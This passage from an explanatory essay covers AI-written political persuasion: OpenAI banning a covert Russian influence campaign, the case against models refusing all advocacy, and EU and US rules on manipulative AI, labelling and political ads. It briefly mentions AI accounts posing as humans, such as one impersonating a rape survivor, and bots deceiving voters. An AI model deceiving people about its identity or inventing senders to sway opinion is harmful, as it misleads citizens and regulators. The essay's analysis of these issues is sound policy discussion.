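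A company can enforce such a policy only after it notices a violation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced a ban on accounts that had promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel while hiding their Russian origins. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Critics think this kind of enforcement starts too late. When OpenAI decided in April 2025 to handle persuasion through its terms of service, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher found the decision reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release.

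### Whether models should refuse to write advocacy

A company could avoid these judgments by having its models refuse all political advocacy, but people with legitimate reasons to ask would then get no help. A parent who wants the council to replace the pipes needs a letter that argues one side, just as a defendant needs a lawyer who does. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* makes a broader case for "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

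Refusal would also do little to stop a well-funded campaign, which can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers or hire writers, while the parent is more likely to give up. The better objection to helping everyone is that the help can change what people say. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) warns that readers can misjudge people who write with AI and what they think. If residents are mainly worried about their children but send the council polished arguments about loyalty, the council learns less about them.

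A model can reduce that risk without refusing the request by asking the parent for their own reasons before it writes, and by separately telling them the strongest objection so that they know how the council may respond. It could reasonably refuse to write letters from invented residents or to make up a personal history, because an honest citizen needs neither.

### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. All of the following must apply:

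- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- it materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision
- people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

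An open argument from fairness or loyalty would almost certainly be lawful, since giving a reason is not a deceptive technique and doesn't impair anyone's judgment. An AI account that poses as a rape survivor deceives people, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it impaired their judgment and caused significant harm. Changing someone's opinion on a policy by a few points is unlikely to qualify as significant harm. The ban is therefore narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation, which don't require harm.

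The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk if voters are directly exposed to their output. This brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. It also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign whose staff check its leaflets could probably rely on that exception. Evidence from Gallegos and colleagues suggests that the missing label would make little difference to how persuasive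 the leaflets are.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, is more relevant to moral matching. It has applied in full since October 2025 and covers paid political messages and political messages from parties and campaigns, including those designed to influence local votes and legislation. It doesn't cover opinions people express in a personal capacity. Advertisers must label the messages and name the sponsor, and if they use personal data to choose the audience, they must also explain the main criteria. To target ads online, they may use only data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or religious beliefs.

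A paid leaflet for new pipes would need a label and a sponsor's name whatever its moral frame. An online campaign that inferred residents' loyalty scores from their purchases and sent each of them a matching advertisement would break the rule on data. The scores might also count as sensitive data because EU law protects "philosophical beliefs", though it is debatable whether a loyalty score reveals such a belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. A chatbot can learn what people value by talking to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using the regulation as a model for chatbot rules, which would include disclosure of what a system is trying to do as well as what it is.

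### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of either European law. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including one-sided arguments and many false statements. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections because it violated the First Amendment. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have required labels on AI-generated content, but neither became law. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke" AI covers which models federal agencies may buy, so it does not limit what campaigns may write with AI.

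Existing rules mostly concern who is speaking. Federal law requires many campaign advertisements to state who paid for them. It also forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently speaking on behalf of an opponent, and the Federal Election Commission confirmed in 2024 that this applies whatever technology they use. Since 2024, the Federal Communications Commission has treated AI-generated voices as artificial voices under an older law, so callers need consent for most automated calls that use them.

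California's law on bots, in force since 2019, comes closest to covering conduct like the Reddit experiment. It forbids using a bot to deceive a Californian about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot has a complete defence, and the law doesn't cover letters to a regulator, because no election is involved. Prosecutors can still pursue people who invent the senders of such letters. In 2021, three companies that had supplied fake comments on the federal proposal on internet regulation agreed to pay New York more than $4 million in penalties.
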